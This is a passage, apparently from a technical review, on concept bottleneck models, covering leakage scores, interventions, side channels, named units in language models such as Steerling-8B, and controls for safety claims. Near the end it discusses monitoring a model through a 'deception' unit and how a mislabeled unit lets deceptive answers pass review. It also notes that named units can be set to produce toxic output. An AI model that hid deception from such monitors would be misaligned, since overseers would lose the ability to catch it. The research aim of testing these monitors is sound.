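The concept embedding model also contains information it hardly uses. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings of robots with unfamiliar feet could tell whether such feet were pointed or flat with 99% accuracy. When the classifier was instead trained on robots with familiar feet, as the model's own label predictor had been, its accuracy on unfamiliar feet ranged from 30% to 90% across four training runs.

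The leakage scores come from one training run per model, so the small difference between the concept embedding and probabilistic models may not be reliable. The energy-based model's low score is less likely to be an accident, because the model's design clearly explains it.

### What the scores require

CTL, ICL and LEAK all need the true concept values of the test examples, and errors in those values can look like leakage. In the example of the 100 x-rays, a unit that reports bone spurs perfectly and carries nothing else contains 0.278 bits about the severity. If annotators mislabel 10% of the x-rays at random, their labels match the severity 74% of the time instead of 80% and contain only 0.173 bits about it. The unit's CTL is then 0.105, higher than that of the concept embedding model in the robot test. Skirzyński and colleagues list noisy concept labels as a problem in most of the ten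 data sets that developers of concept bottleneck models use most often.

Like the shuffled-concept control, CTL can miss leakage because the bird labels are assigned by species. A hard "black wings" unit that really detects species can match those labels perfectly and score zero.

Estimating the scores also requires enough data. CTL replaces negative differences with zero before averaging, so random errors do not cancel out. If a model has no leakage and each unit's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average score will be about 0.008 instead of zero. Developers could measure this background level by running the same estimator on units built to contain only their concepts.

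The leakage score usually can't be calculated for pathway units because the pathway's true activity wasn't measured. For example, a researcher can estimate how much information P-NET's DNA repair unit carries about metastasis, but the score also requires I(C; Y), the information that the tumour's true DNA repair activity carries about metastasis. Nobody measured that activity in those patients, so the unit's leakage could be anything from zero to all the information it carries about metastasis.

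Using the average activity of the pathway's genes as the true value would not solve the problem. If the network found a weighting of those genes that followed the real process more closely than the average did, its better predictions could count as leakage. The scores could be computed for the simulated plants of Kontolati and colleagues, because their true hormone and sugar levels are known. But the scores would not reveal a reversed unit, because mutual information stays the same when every value changes sign. The DNA repair unit in the three-gene network, for example, would get the same score if its sign were flipped.

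## Setting a unit by hand and watching the prediction

Leakage scores describe what a unit contains but don't measure how the label predictor uses it. In Koh and colleagues' x-ray models, changing the label predictor alone altered how much corrections helped, even though the units kept the same activations. If one model's label predictor relies on the "bone spur" unit and another's ignores it, switching the unit from "absent" to "present" on one x-ray changes the first model's prediction but not the second's. Interventions can therefore test the use requirement when concept accuracy cannot.

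Researchers usually run the test on many examples. They set the units to their concepts' true values in random order and record the model's accuracy after each correction, which gives an intervention curve. If the label predictor uses each unit as the concept it is named after, accuracy should rise. The start of the curve depends on the values the units computed, but by the end the researchers have replaced all of those values, so the final accuracy doesn't depend on them.

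### When a correct correction spoils the prediction

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explained how leakage can make this test fail. Their example is a model that tells cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail", which both animals have. The encoder can still signal the species by giving cats a slightly higher value for fur and dogs a slightly higher value for tail. With some invented values for a picture of a dog, and a label predictor that answers "cat" when fur is higher, the effect of a correction is easy to see:

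| Correction | Fur | Tail | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.97 | Dog |
| Fur set to 1 | 1 | 0.97 | Cat |
| Both set to 1 | 1 | 1 | Undecided |

The user has told the model something true, and a correct prediction has become wrong.

Havasi and colleagues measured the effect of correcting concepts by hand on the bird photographs and on hospital records, where the task is to calculate a warning score from signs such as fever and low blood pressure. Both concept lists were complete, so the correct concept values were enough to determine the right answer. Yet soft models with joint or sequential training still made mistakes after every concept had been corrected, and their accuracy fell quickly as more concepts were corrected. Soft models with independent training improved, as did hard models.

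On the bird data, the soft models used a linear label predictor and the hard models used a small two-layer network, which might have helped the hard models. But the independent soft models also improved with a linear predictor, so the difference in label predictors cannot be the whole explanation.

### Unnamed units and concepts that depend on one another

Hard concepts prevent the cat-and-dog code, but they can reduce accuracy. Havasi and colleagues traced the drop in accuracy to two causes and proposed a fix for each.

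One cause is that an ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately. If it is unsure whether an animal has fur or scales and gives each a probability of 0.5, it implies a 25% chance that the animal has both. Their remedy is to predict the concepts in sequence, so that each prediction takes account of the ones before it. When a user corrects a concept, the model samples many combinations of concepts and gives more weight to those that fit the correction, so concepts earlier in the sequence can change as well. These are the results on the birds:

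| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard, concepts predicted separately | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Getting all 112 concepts right is a strict standard. A model that was right about each concept 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 112 right on only 3% of photographs. Still, the joint model almost never meets this standard, even though it identifies the species as well as the best hard model does.

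Predicting in sequence is slow, and on the hospital records it raised the time for one pass through the training data from 27 to 173 seconds. Makonnen and colleagues describe a later model that avoids this step by learning directly how the concepts vary together. Modelling these relationships does not necessarily bring back leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy on its own concept predictions with its accuracy when every concept is revealed. Accuracy should drop when the concepts are revealed if the model relies on anything besides their values. The latent class model, which also learns relationships between concepts, showed no sign of leakage in this test.

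The other cause is an incomplete concept list. Havasi's team added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units that learn whatever the list leaves out, with 100 units for the birds and 20 for the hospital records. To base a prediction on the named concepts alone, a user can switch the side channel off. The model then estimates the unnamed units from the named ones instead of from the input.

To measure how much the list leaves out, they defined a completeness score:

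completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

The numerator is the information that the true concepts C contain about the answer Y, and the denominator is the information that C and the input X together contain about Y. In the earlier example, where the answer is "yes" if at least two of three concepts are true, a list with only two of the concepts provides 0.5 bits out of 1, so its completeness is 0.5.

Havasi and colleagues found that corrections still worked in models with a side channel, although Koh and colleagues had worried that the channel might carry the answer and make corrections useless. On the hospital records, models with a side channel and a partial list of concepts responded to corrections exactly as well as a model trained on the full list. This is probably because the label predictor was trained on the true concept values alongside the unnamed units, so it learned to rely on both.

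### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's position paper generalises from this kind of training to argue for controlling leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Concept lists in real applications are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. For example, a model cannot reliably recognise reptiles from a list that omits scales. For the model to be accurate, the missing information has to reach the label predictor some other way, which is leakage by the usual definition.

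He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose the representation of each concept i has a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention overwrites, and a remainder Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. R stands for all the remainders together, Ĉ₋ᵢ for the representations of all the other concepts, and C₋ᵢ for their true values. The conditions are

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

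Sufficiency means that the remainder contains all the information in the input that helps predict the answer and is missing from the concepts. Localization means that everything a concept adds to the prediction is in the part that an intervention changes. If the remainder contained a second copy of "black wings", correcting the named unit would not change that copy, and the label predictor could still use it.

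To encourage both, he adds a term to the training loss. For each training example, the model sets every concept to its true value, predicts the answer, and pays a penalty if the answer is wrong. The link to sufficiency takes one line. With a flexible enough label predictor, the lowest achievable value of this term is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can reduce the total only by putting more of the information about Y that C lacks into R. The proof assumes localization rather than establishing it. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that localization occurs because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the unit where training always puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

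His main test uses the birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model has 500 unnamed units alongside the 22 named ones, while the non-leaky model has only the named units and uses independent training.

| Measure | Leaky, with the new term | Non-leaky |
|---|---|---|
| Species right | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Mean AUC for the concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The leaky model also had a significantly larger area under its intervention curve, though much of the difference probably reflects its higher starting accuracy. Without the new term, the leaky model's accuracy did not rise as concepts were corrected. The same pattern appeared on four other tasks. One of these has 717 classes and only about 20 photographs of each. For that task, 75% of the unnamed units were also switched off at random during training, to stop them memorising photographs and to push the label predictor towards the named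 concepts.

He then asked whether the two models use the concepts in the same way. Both have linear label predictors, with one weight per unit for each species, so he compared the five largest weights for every species. The leaky model shared an average of 4.31 of its top five with the non-leaky model. Two non-leaky models with different starting weights shared 4.45, and the difference is not statistically significant. A leaky model without the new term shared only 2.01. Random choices would give an overlap of about 1.1 between two non-leaky models and 0.05 between a leaky and a non-leaky one, so 4.31 is far above chance. The new term leads the label predictor to give the named units large weights, and to do so for much the same species as the non-leaky model, which has no other units to use.

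### A network that never had a concept loss

One experiment in the paper removes the concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network and assigned a concept to each of 22 units in its second-to-last layer, with no part of the loss comparing these units with concept labels. He kept the new loss term, so during training he repeatedly overwrote the units with the true concept values and penalised wrong answers. The network became responsive to corrections, and its units came to track their assigned concepts with a mean AUC of 0.808.

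The concept labels therefore did reach this network indirectly. When training overwrites the 22 units, their values are constants, so the new term cannot adjust the weights that normally produce them. But it can train the label predictor to treat a 1 in the seventh unit as "black wings", for example. The ordinary task loss then trains the encoder to make that unit high for birds with black wings, because this improves the species predictions.

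So intervention training can give a unit some of its meaning by first giving it a use. But with an AUC of 0.808, the unit still ranks a bird with the concept below one without it in about 19% of pairs, compared with 6% for units trained directly on the labels. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) had reported something similar in another model, which stayed highly responsive to corrections when the weight of its concept loss was set to zero.

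The same experiment shows that a good intervention curve is little evidence that the units track their concepts. Once a user has set all 22 units, the prediction is the same whether the units' AUC was 0.94, 0.81 or 0.5.

Accuracy that rises as units are corrected does not prove that the concepts mean anything either. We could replace the 22 bird attributes with 22 coin tosses for each species and keep the names. The tosses have about four million possible combinations, so 200 species would almost certainly all get different ones. A label predictor trained on these values could identify nearly every bird when given the correct values. Accuracy would rise with each correction, probably further than with the real attributes, which leave many species indistinguishable. The unit called "black wings" would pass this test even though its values had nothing to do with wings.

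### Corrections made one at a time

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a follow-up that Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, proved that sufficiency and localization do not guarantee that a correction helps. Their counterexample has one named concept C and one missing factor U, each 0 or 1, and the answer is C + bU. With b = 10, the answer is 11 when both are 1. The unnamed unit does not store U itself. It stores whether U differs from the *named unit's value*, and the label predictor undoes this by adding 10 whenever the two units differ. Suppose C and U are both 1 but the named unit wrongly outputs 0:

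| | Named unit | Unnamed unit | Prediction | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 11 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 11 |

Correcting the named unit raises the error from 1 to 10, because the unnamed unit's signal was meaningful only in combination with the named unit's mistaken value. If the named unit is wrong 1% of the time, localization holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits out of 1.

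This weakens Espinosa Zarlenga's argument less than it might seem to. He already says in his position paper that benign leakage cannot by itself make a model responsive, since responsiveness also depends on the label predictor. The training term would also penalise this network heavily, because it measures the error after correction.

The more practical problem is that the training term only covers the case where someone corrects every concept, while a radiologist might correct one or two. Verghese and colleagues trained models with side channels on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the training term, correcting every concept helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average loss was at some point higher than before any correction.

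They added a second term to penalise any single correction that raises the loss. This reduced the share to 51.4% and left accuracy almost unchanged at about 78%. The increases were small even without the second term, when the worst point raised the average loss by 0.0054, compared with 0.0004 with it. But these are averages over all the photographs, so improvements on some photographs can offset large errors on others.

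Correcting only some concepts can cause problems even when the concept list is complete. If a user sets "fur" to present and leaves "scales" present too, the label predictor receives a combination that did not occur in training. Havasi's sequential model reduces this risk by revising the other concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* takes the opposite approach to Espinosa Zarlenga and trains each unit to contain only information about its concept. The concept then determines what value an intervention should set, and the unit holds no other information that a correction could erase.

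### What the unnamed units contribute

A model can respond correctly to every named unit and still base much of its prediction on the unnamed ones. With a linear label predictor like the one in the bird experiment, the response to a correction contains no information about them at all. Suppose a knee model computes

severity score = 2 × bone spur + 2 × joint narrowing + 3 × u

where u is an unnamed unit that detects a mark printed on x-rays by a hospital that treats severe cases. Setting "bone spur" from 0 to 1 raises the score by 2. It would also raise it by 2 if the weight on u were zero. No series of interventions on the named units could distinguish a model that relies on the hospital's mark from one that ignores it.

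The overlap of the top five weights does not settle the question either, because many small weights can together add more to a species' score than a few large ones. Five named units with weights of 2 can add at most 10. Five hundred unnamed units with weights of 0.1 would add 50 if each had an activation of 1, and their activations can exceed 1. The accuracy figures suggest that the unnamed units matter a great deal. The leaky model is right on at least 26% of photographs that the non-leaky model gets wrong, and after several corrections it does better than the non-leaky model with all 22 concepts supplied.

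Switching the side channel off is a more direct test. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, define a Sidechannel Independence Score, the share of predictions that stay the same when the side channel no longer depends on the input. They report a margin of error of two percentage points either way on 1,000 test examples, but the bound they use gives about four. They point out that a model can respond well to interventions while its side channel still carries a lot of information about the task.

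Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy had low independence scores, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient and the label predictor was flexible enough to use them. The models were therefore relying on the side channel for predictions they could have made from the named units. Havasi's completeness score would not detect this, because it measures what the concepts *could* explain. When Debot and Marra penalised reliance on the side channel, models on that task reached high accuracy without it. Where the concept list was incomplete, developers had to give up some accuracy to make models independent of the side channel.

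Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful. Experts often only partly explain their own decisions, and he sees no reason to prefer a model that explains just as little and is wrong far more often. This seems right for a radiologist who wants to supply what she can see and get a more accurate grade. The leaky model is more accurate and still responds to her corrections, and she can judge it by its results.

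He also argues that with an incomplete list even a non-leaky model cannot fully explain its predictions. This confuses explaining a bird's species with explaining the model's prediction. Twenty-two attributes cannot fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but if a model's label predictor receives only 22 hard values, those values fully determine its prediction, including any mistakes. What made the encoder produce each value would still need to be explained.

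This difference matters most when people read the explanation to find out whether a model is reasoning in a way they would not accept. Designers name the concepts that ought to matter, and nobody would list "printed by the hospital that treats severe cases" as a sign of arthritis. If the model uses the mark, it will probably do so through an unnamed unit. The named units can be accurate, responsive and weighted as an expert would weight them, and the explanation will look sound because it omits the part that is wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but he treats them as a problem of neural networks in general and does not try to solve it. His results therefore support using leaky models for accurate prediction with human help, but do not show whether such models are fit for detecting unwanted reasoning.

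### Noisy pictures and changed backgrounds

An intervention replaces a named unit's value but leaves the side channel reading the original input. If that input is unlike anything in the training data, the side channel can go wrong in ways that no correction reaches. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. They tested it by turning scattered pixels of the bird photographs black or white, using the full list of 112 concepts:

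| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 71.0% | 98.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc model | 69.0% | 83.5% | 3.8% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc model with side channel | 71.8% | 88.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

After full correction, the plain bottleneck scores the same on clean and noisy photographs because its label predictor no longer receives anything from the picture. The closest comparison is between the two post-hoc models, which add a concept layer to an already trained network. With every concept corrected, the one with a side channel scores about 5 points higher than the other on clean photographs and about 33 points lower on noisy ones. An intervention test on clean photographs alone would have favoured the model that fails on noisy ones.

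Their remedy, MixCEM, represents each concept by two parts, one that is the same for every picture and one that depends on the picture. It multiplies the second part by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its uncertainty in bits. At p = 0.99 the model keeps 92% of the picture-dependent part, and at p = 0.5 it keeps none. Noisy pictures tend to make concept predictions uncertain, so the model relies less on leaked information when it is least trustworthy. On one task with a short concept list, MixCEM's accuracy on noisy pictures after corrections was up to about 48 points higher than that of a standard concept embedding model.

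The team also used a version of the bird data in which each species appears against a typical background during training but not in the test. Like the hospital's mark, the background predicts the answer during training without being part of the bird. When the concept list was incomplete and every concept on it was corrected, MixCEM was more than 10 points more accurate than a leading rival also trained with interventions. But its safeguard depends on uncertainty, which a clear photograph of a familiar bird against the wrong background may not cause. It also depends on someone being able to supply the concepts. If an x-ray is so blurred that the radiologist cannot tell whether there is a bone spur, she cannot correct that concept, and the leaked information may still reach the label predictor.

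## Language models with named units

A bird classifier can work without unnamed units if its designer accepts lower accuracy, but a language model needs them because no list of concepts is long enough to determine the next word. It writes by scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, picking a likely one, and repeating the process. Knowing that a passage is about sport and sounds cheerful still leaves thousands of candidates.

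Some teams build language models with named units and offer them as a safety tool. Guide Labs, the most ambitious of them, says in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that turning its model's named concepts up or down can replace thousands of safety training examples. The company's chief executive, Adebayo, argues in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) that developers should engineer models to be auditable and steerable from the start instead of reverse-engineering them afterwards.

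### Concept labels that contain the answer

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, converted existing language models into two kinds of named model, one that classifies texts and one that writes them. They built the classifier in five steps:

1. Ask ChatGPT for concepts that suit each class, such as sports news.
2. Score every training text against every concept with a model that turns phrases and texts into lists of numbers and compares them.
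3. Change a score to zero if it is negative or if ChatGPT wrote the concept for a different class from the text's own.
4. Train one unit per concept to match the corrected scores.
5. Train a linear layer to predict the class from the units, with a penalty that keeps most weights at or near zero.

The third step raises accuracy on news articles from 90.1% to 94.5%, close to an ordinary model's 95.1%. On Yelp reviews, it raises accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the ordinary model's 97.8%.

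It also puts the correct class into the concept labels. A sports article keeps positive scores only for sports concepts, so its pattern of zeros reveals its class. A nonsense phrase assigned to sports would therefore train its unit to detect sports, as with VLG-CBM's pictures, as long as some sports articles scored above zero on it. Sun and colleagues' main experiments don't compare the concept names with random or shuffled ones, and the classifier's accuracy can't replace that comparison.

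Human workers rated from 1 to 5 how well the texts that activated a unit most matched its concept. The average rating was 4.12, compared with 2.75 for a baseline adapted from two earlier methods. These ratings cover only the texts that activate a unit most, so a "championship results" unit that responds to all sports news might still score well if match reports activate it most strongly.

To test whether the Yelp model used the unit "overpriced", the team deleted it, and the model's classification of 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews complained about price. This is encouraging, but the figure should be compared with the share of all negative reviews that complain about price. If that share were 70%, deleting almost any negative unit would give a similar result.

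### Same accuracy, different control

The text-generating version has named units alongside a layer of unnamed ones, and a final linear layer uses both to score the next token. The units are named after the classes in the training data, such as world, sport, business and technology news.

Sun and colleagues used adversarial training to stop the final layer from relying on the unnamed units alone. They trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed layer, while training that layer to keep the classifier's predictions uncertain. They then tested whether the named units controlled the generated text by setting one to 100 and the others to 0, generating text without a prompt, and using another model to classify it.

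| Data (number of classes) | Concept accuracy, without and with contest | Steering success without contest | Steering success with contest | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 reviews (2) | 96.8%, 96.4% | 57% | 82% | 50% |
| Yelp reviews (2) | 98.3%, 98.6% | 69% | 95% | 50% |
| AG News (4) | 94.2%, 94.4% | 52% | 85% | 25% |
| DBpedia entries (14) | 99.3%, 99.2% | 21% | 76% | 7% |

The contest barely changes how well the units track their concepts, but it changes how much they control the text.

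This steering test is better evidence for the names than the classifier's accuracy, because the judge compares the text with the name, so a "sport" unit that produced business news would fail. But the names are few and broad, and a setting of 100 may be far above any value the unit reaches on ordinary text. The contest also removes only what a linear classifier can detect, so the unnamed layer could still hold the concept in a form that such a classifier misses.

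For a safety demonstration, the team trained a chatbot with four named units. Two indicate whether the user's query is benign or harmful, and two control whether the response is benign or toxic. The chatbot recognised harmful queries with 99.96% accuracy, and its responses matched the chosen setting 91% of the time. Anyone with access to the units can also set them to produce toxic responses.

### Training against the leakage score

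*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* describes f-CBM, which classifies text, with or without pictures, but does not generate it. It has no unnamed path. Its training loss includes the square of each unit's estimated concepts-task leakage. Negative estimates are squared too, not set to zero, so training penalises a unit for carrying too little information about the answer as well as too much. f-CBM also replaces the linear label predictor with one that learns a separate curve for each concept and class, so that training is less likely to make the units encode what a linear predictor cannot compute.

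On AG News, f-CBM was as accurate as an ordinary network (90.6%) and had a leakage score of 0.005. An independently trained model had a score of 0.028 but was only 86.6% accurate, and two other concept models had leakage scores above 0.2. A low score is weaker evidence of low leakage when the model was trained directly to reduce that score, and averaging over many units can obscure a leak that they share.

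An intervention test gives separate support. On news articles with pictures, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy kept rising as the researchers replaced more of its concept values with the target values. However, those targets are similarity scores from other models, not human judgements. The label predictor evidently uses the units as such scores, but the test does not show whether a reader would recognise the concepts. The team also did not compare f-CBM with a version trained on shuffled names.

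### How Steerling-8B assigns its names

Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named units. Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains where the names come from. An AI model tagged 44 million short passages with words and phrases. Software grouped the tags into clusters, and an AI model named each cluster. Another model then assigned the resulting concepts to 11 billion passages of training text.

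The labels apply to whole passages, so training cannot tell the model which word expresses a concept. It asks only that the unit respond somewhere in the passage. If kₜ is the unit's activation at token t, the predicted probability that the passage contains the concept is

1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

The units sit between the main body of the model and the final layer that scores tokens. The main body produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers, and the concept module splits it into three parts:

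h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is the sum of the named units' contributions. Each contribution is the unit's activation multiplied by a direction, a list of 4,096 numbers learned for the unit's concept. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unnamed units. The third, ε, is the remainder. Because the final layer is linear, each token's score is the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

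The model averages 51.6% across seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B and 60.0% for Llama 3 8B, both of which used more computing power. It is therefore usable for a model of its size, even with named units.

### An exact breakdown with arbitrary names

The final layer receives the same hidden state, h, that it would receive without the module. Since ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, the sum of k̂, û and ε is always h, as the technical report notes. This contradicts Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, which describes the module as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

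Suppose the token "shares" has a score of 3.0, made up of 1.2 from the named units, 1.5 from the unnamed ones and 0.3 from ε. If we scrambled the named units so that they contributed −0.4, ε would become 1.9 and the score would still be 3.0. The prediction would be the same with any set of names.

Training counters this by randomly dropping ε, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, to make the model rely on it less. Guide Labs describes ε in the software's documentation as a "small correction term". But when the company trained a smaller model without it, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning where guessing would give 25%, was about 31% instead of 36%.

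Guide Labs measures how much of the output the concepts explain with a ratio of the three contributions to a token's score:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |leftover|)

The final model's ratio averages 0.876. The ratio counts unnamed units as concepts, so the named units' share could be anywhere up to 87.6%. In a small-scale test, giving the unnamed units a larger set of directions raised the ratio from about 0.80 to 0.90, even though the list of named concepts stayed the same.

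The company also points out that its breakdown predicts exactly how much a token's score will change if someone edits a named unit and holds ε fixed. This is true, but it would be equally true of random directions with random names. The technical report accepts part of this point, saying that a "sports" unit with hidden information about gender would still have a correct numerical contribution but an incomplete description.

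An online discussion of the *Steerling-8B* release warns that training units to match labelled concepts could make a model look interpretable even if those concepts don't affect its decisions. Editing a unit does change the output, but in ordinary use the value the unit computes makes no difference, because ε compensates for it.

### Do Steerling's units match their names?

Guide Labs compared its names with wrong ones for the labelled text, but not for the model's units. People saw words that were unusually common in passages with a given label and rated from 1 to 5 how well several names fitted them. The company's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them. These results, from 34 concepts, support the view that the labels describe real topics.

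An AI judge rated how well each unit's name fits the tokens that the unit's direction promotes most. The average was 3.77 out of 5. Guide Labs does not report how the same tokens score under another concept's name, so it is hard to tell how generous the judge was.

One experiment shows that this score can change while ability stays the same. Early in training, the final layer receives contributions based on the concept labels instead of the units' own predictions. When the company phased out the labels completely in a smaller model, the judge's score stalled near 2.6, but it reached about 3.7 when the company kept using them half of the time. The two models did equally well on the language tests.

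The company's measure of tracking also lacks a baseline. Steerling's concept loss, which compares its units with the automatic labels, is 0.002, but a small loss is easy to achieve because almost every label is "absent". If the loss is an average over concepts and a typical passage has ten labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same low probability would score about 0.0027.

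### Steering and suppression

Steering Steerling with its own concepts worked poorly after 1.2 trillion tokens of training. Guide Labs picked 72 concepts at random, added each one's direction to the hidden state in several layers, and had an AI judge score the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low.

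| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before extra training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before extra training, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After extra training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

About a third of the concepts never activated their units at any steering strength. The company attributed this to the fact that training had not included such edits, so it added short training phases that taught the model to activate the unit when given the concept's direction, and to favour words common in passages with that label. Steering improved, but its combined score was still no higher than a plain prompt's score before the extra training.

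The practice phases complicate the use requirement, because they teach the model what to write when it receives a direction. A useful control would give each direction a random list of words and run the same practice. If the model learned those lists just as easily, successful steering would be weak evidence of what the units had learned before the practice.

Safety depends more on removing concepts than on adding them. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes finding and suppressing the concepts behind a harmful output, using the example of a prompt that leads the model to write instructions for explosive devices. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* also gives examples of interventions that removed an unwanted concept. Suppression pushes the hidden state away from the concept and lowers the scores of tokens that the concept's direction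 promotes. But dangerous instructions can use ordinary words such as "mix" and "heat". The steering scores in the technical report all measure adding a concept, so they don't measure how often the model still writes harmful instructions after suppression.

### What the tests cover

The main published tests address the four requirements unevenly:

| Model | Tracking | Exclusivity | Use | Stability | Random or shuffled names |
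|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, classifier | Ratings of top texts | No test | One concept deleted | No test | No comparison |
| Sun and colleagues, text writer | Concept accuracy | Unnamed layer only | Steering | No test | No comparison |
| f-CBM | Error against similarity scores | Leakage scores | Corrections | No test | No comparison |
| Steerling-8B | Automatic labels, AI judge | Overlap between named and unnamed parts | Adding concepts | No test | For labels on text, not for units |

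Steerling's exclusivity test measures only linear overlap between the named and unnamed parts. It would miss any nonlinear relationship between them, and it would also miss a "sports" unit that carried gender as well.

Guide Labs argues that a fixed list of concepts gives every training run the same interface, even though the weights differ. The names stay constant, but two runs could still attribute the same sentence to different concepts. The full training occupied 320 processors for about three weeks, so it would be easier to check this by comparing several random starts of the 1.5-billion-parameter models the company used in its experiments.

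### Names that come afterwards, and names for data

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a trained model's activations as a combination of a few active features. A person or another model names each feature only after the autoencoder has learned it, by looking at what activates it. The name is therefore a guess about observed behaviour rather than a training target. Any names for the concepts that Steerling learned without labels would also be guesses of this kind. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that some of these concepts respond to British spelling or broken text encoding.

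Guide Labs criticises sparse autoencoders, citing work by Korznikov and colleagues in which different random seeds produced different features and random baselines matched trained autoencoders on some measures. Both tests would also be suitable for Steerling's named units.

Designers can also name the outputs of a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. They might train one output on human ratings of honesty and another on ratings of helpfulness. If raters gave polished answers high marks for both, the "honesty" output could learn to detect polish. The reward model could still match the raters' overall preferences well, so a better test would be to compare the "honesty" scores of answers that differ only in honesty.

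*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to assign chosen training data to a chosen part of a network. In simplified form, each weight changes by

Δw = −η · α · (gradient of the loss with respect to w)

where η sets the size of the step and α depends on both the training example and the part of the network. With α at 1 the part learns from the example, and with α at 0 it does not. P-NET's mask removes connections for every patient, whereas this one affects only learning and leaves the network's activations as they were.

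A developer could route passages about explosives to one block of units during training, call it the "explosives" block, and later delete it. The routing controls which weights those passages change, but deleting the block may not remove all the information about explosives, because the model may have learned the same facts in other weights from an unlabelled chemistry text. To check the name, the developer could delete the block and test how well the model answers questions about explosives and about other subjects, then repeat the experiment with a block trained on randomly chosen passages.

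## The controls a safety claim about a named unit needs

Suppose a developer builds a language model with a unit named "deception" and claims that the unit shows when the model is being deceptive. To monitor the model, a person reviews each answer for which the unit's activation passes a threshold. If the unit responds to something else, such as sarcasm, reviewers will spend their time on harmless answers while deceptive ones go out without review.

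The claim needs a definition of deception before anyone can test it. The word usually implies an intention, which is hard to establish in a language model. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, therefore look for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. They infer that the model believes a fact if the conversation clearly establishes it, if the model gives the true answer once nothing pushes it to lie, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. A unit that detects knowing falsehoods can miss an answer that is true but misleading, so the developer's claim should not cover such answers.

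Most evidence on claims like this comes from probes, small classifiers that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Training fits the outputs of both probes and concept units to concept labels, so most of the same controls apply. But a probe sits outside the model, so no later layer uses its output.

### What a random network can do

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many small regions without correcting for how many would match by chance.

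Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. A probe on the random network's activations predicted whether film reviews were positive more accurately than guessing would. This was possible because a random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "superb", and a probe can learn the difference.

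One study compared the real BERT with 20 randomized copies. On film reviews, every layer of the real network did better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. On identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the copies. The test is strict with 20 copies, because at the usual cutoff of 0.05 a layer passes only if it beats all of them. The later layers' advantage on film reviews was growing, so a larger test might have confirmed it.

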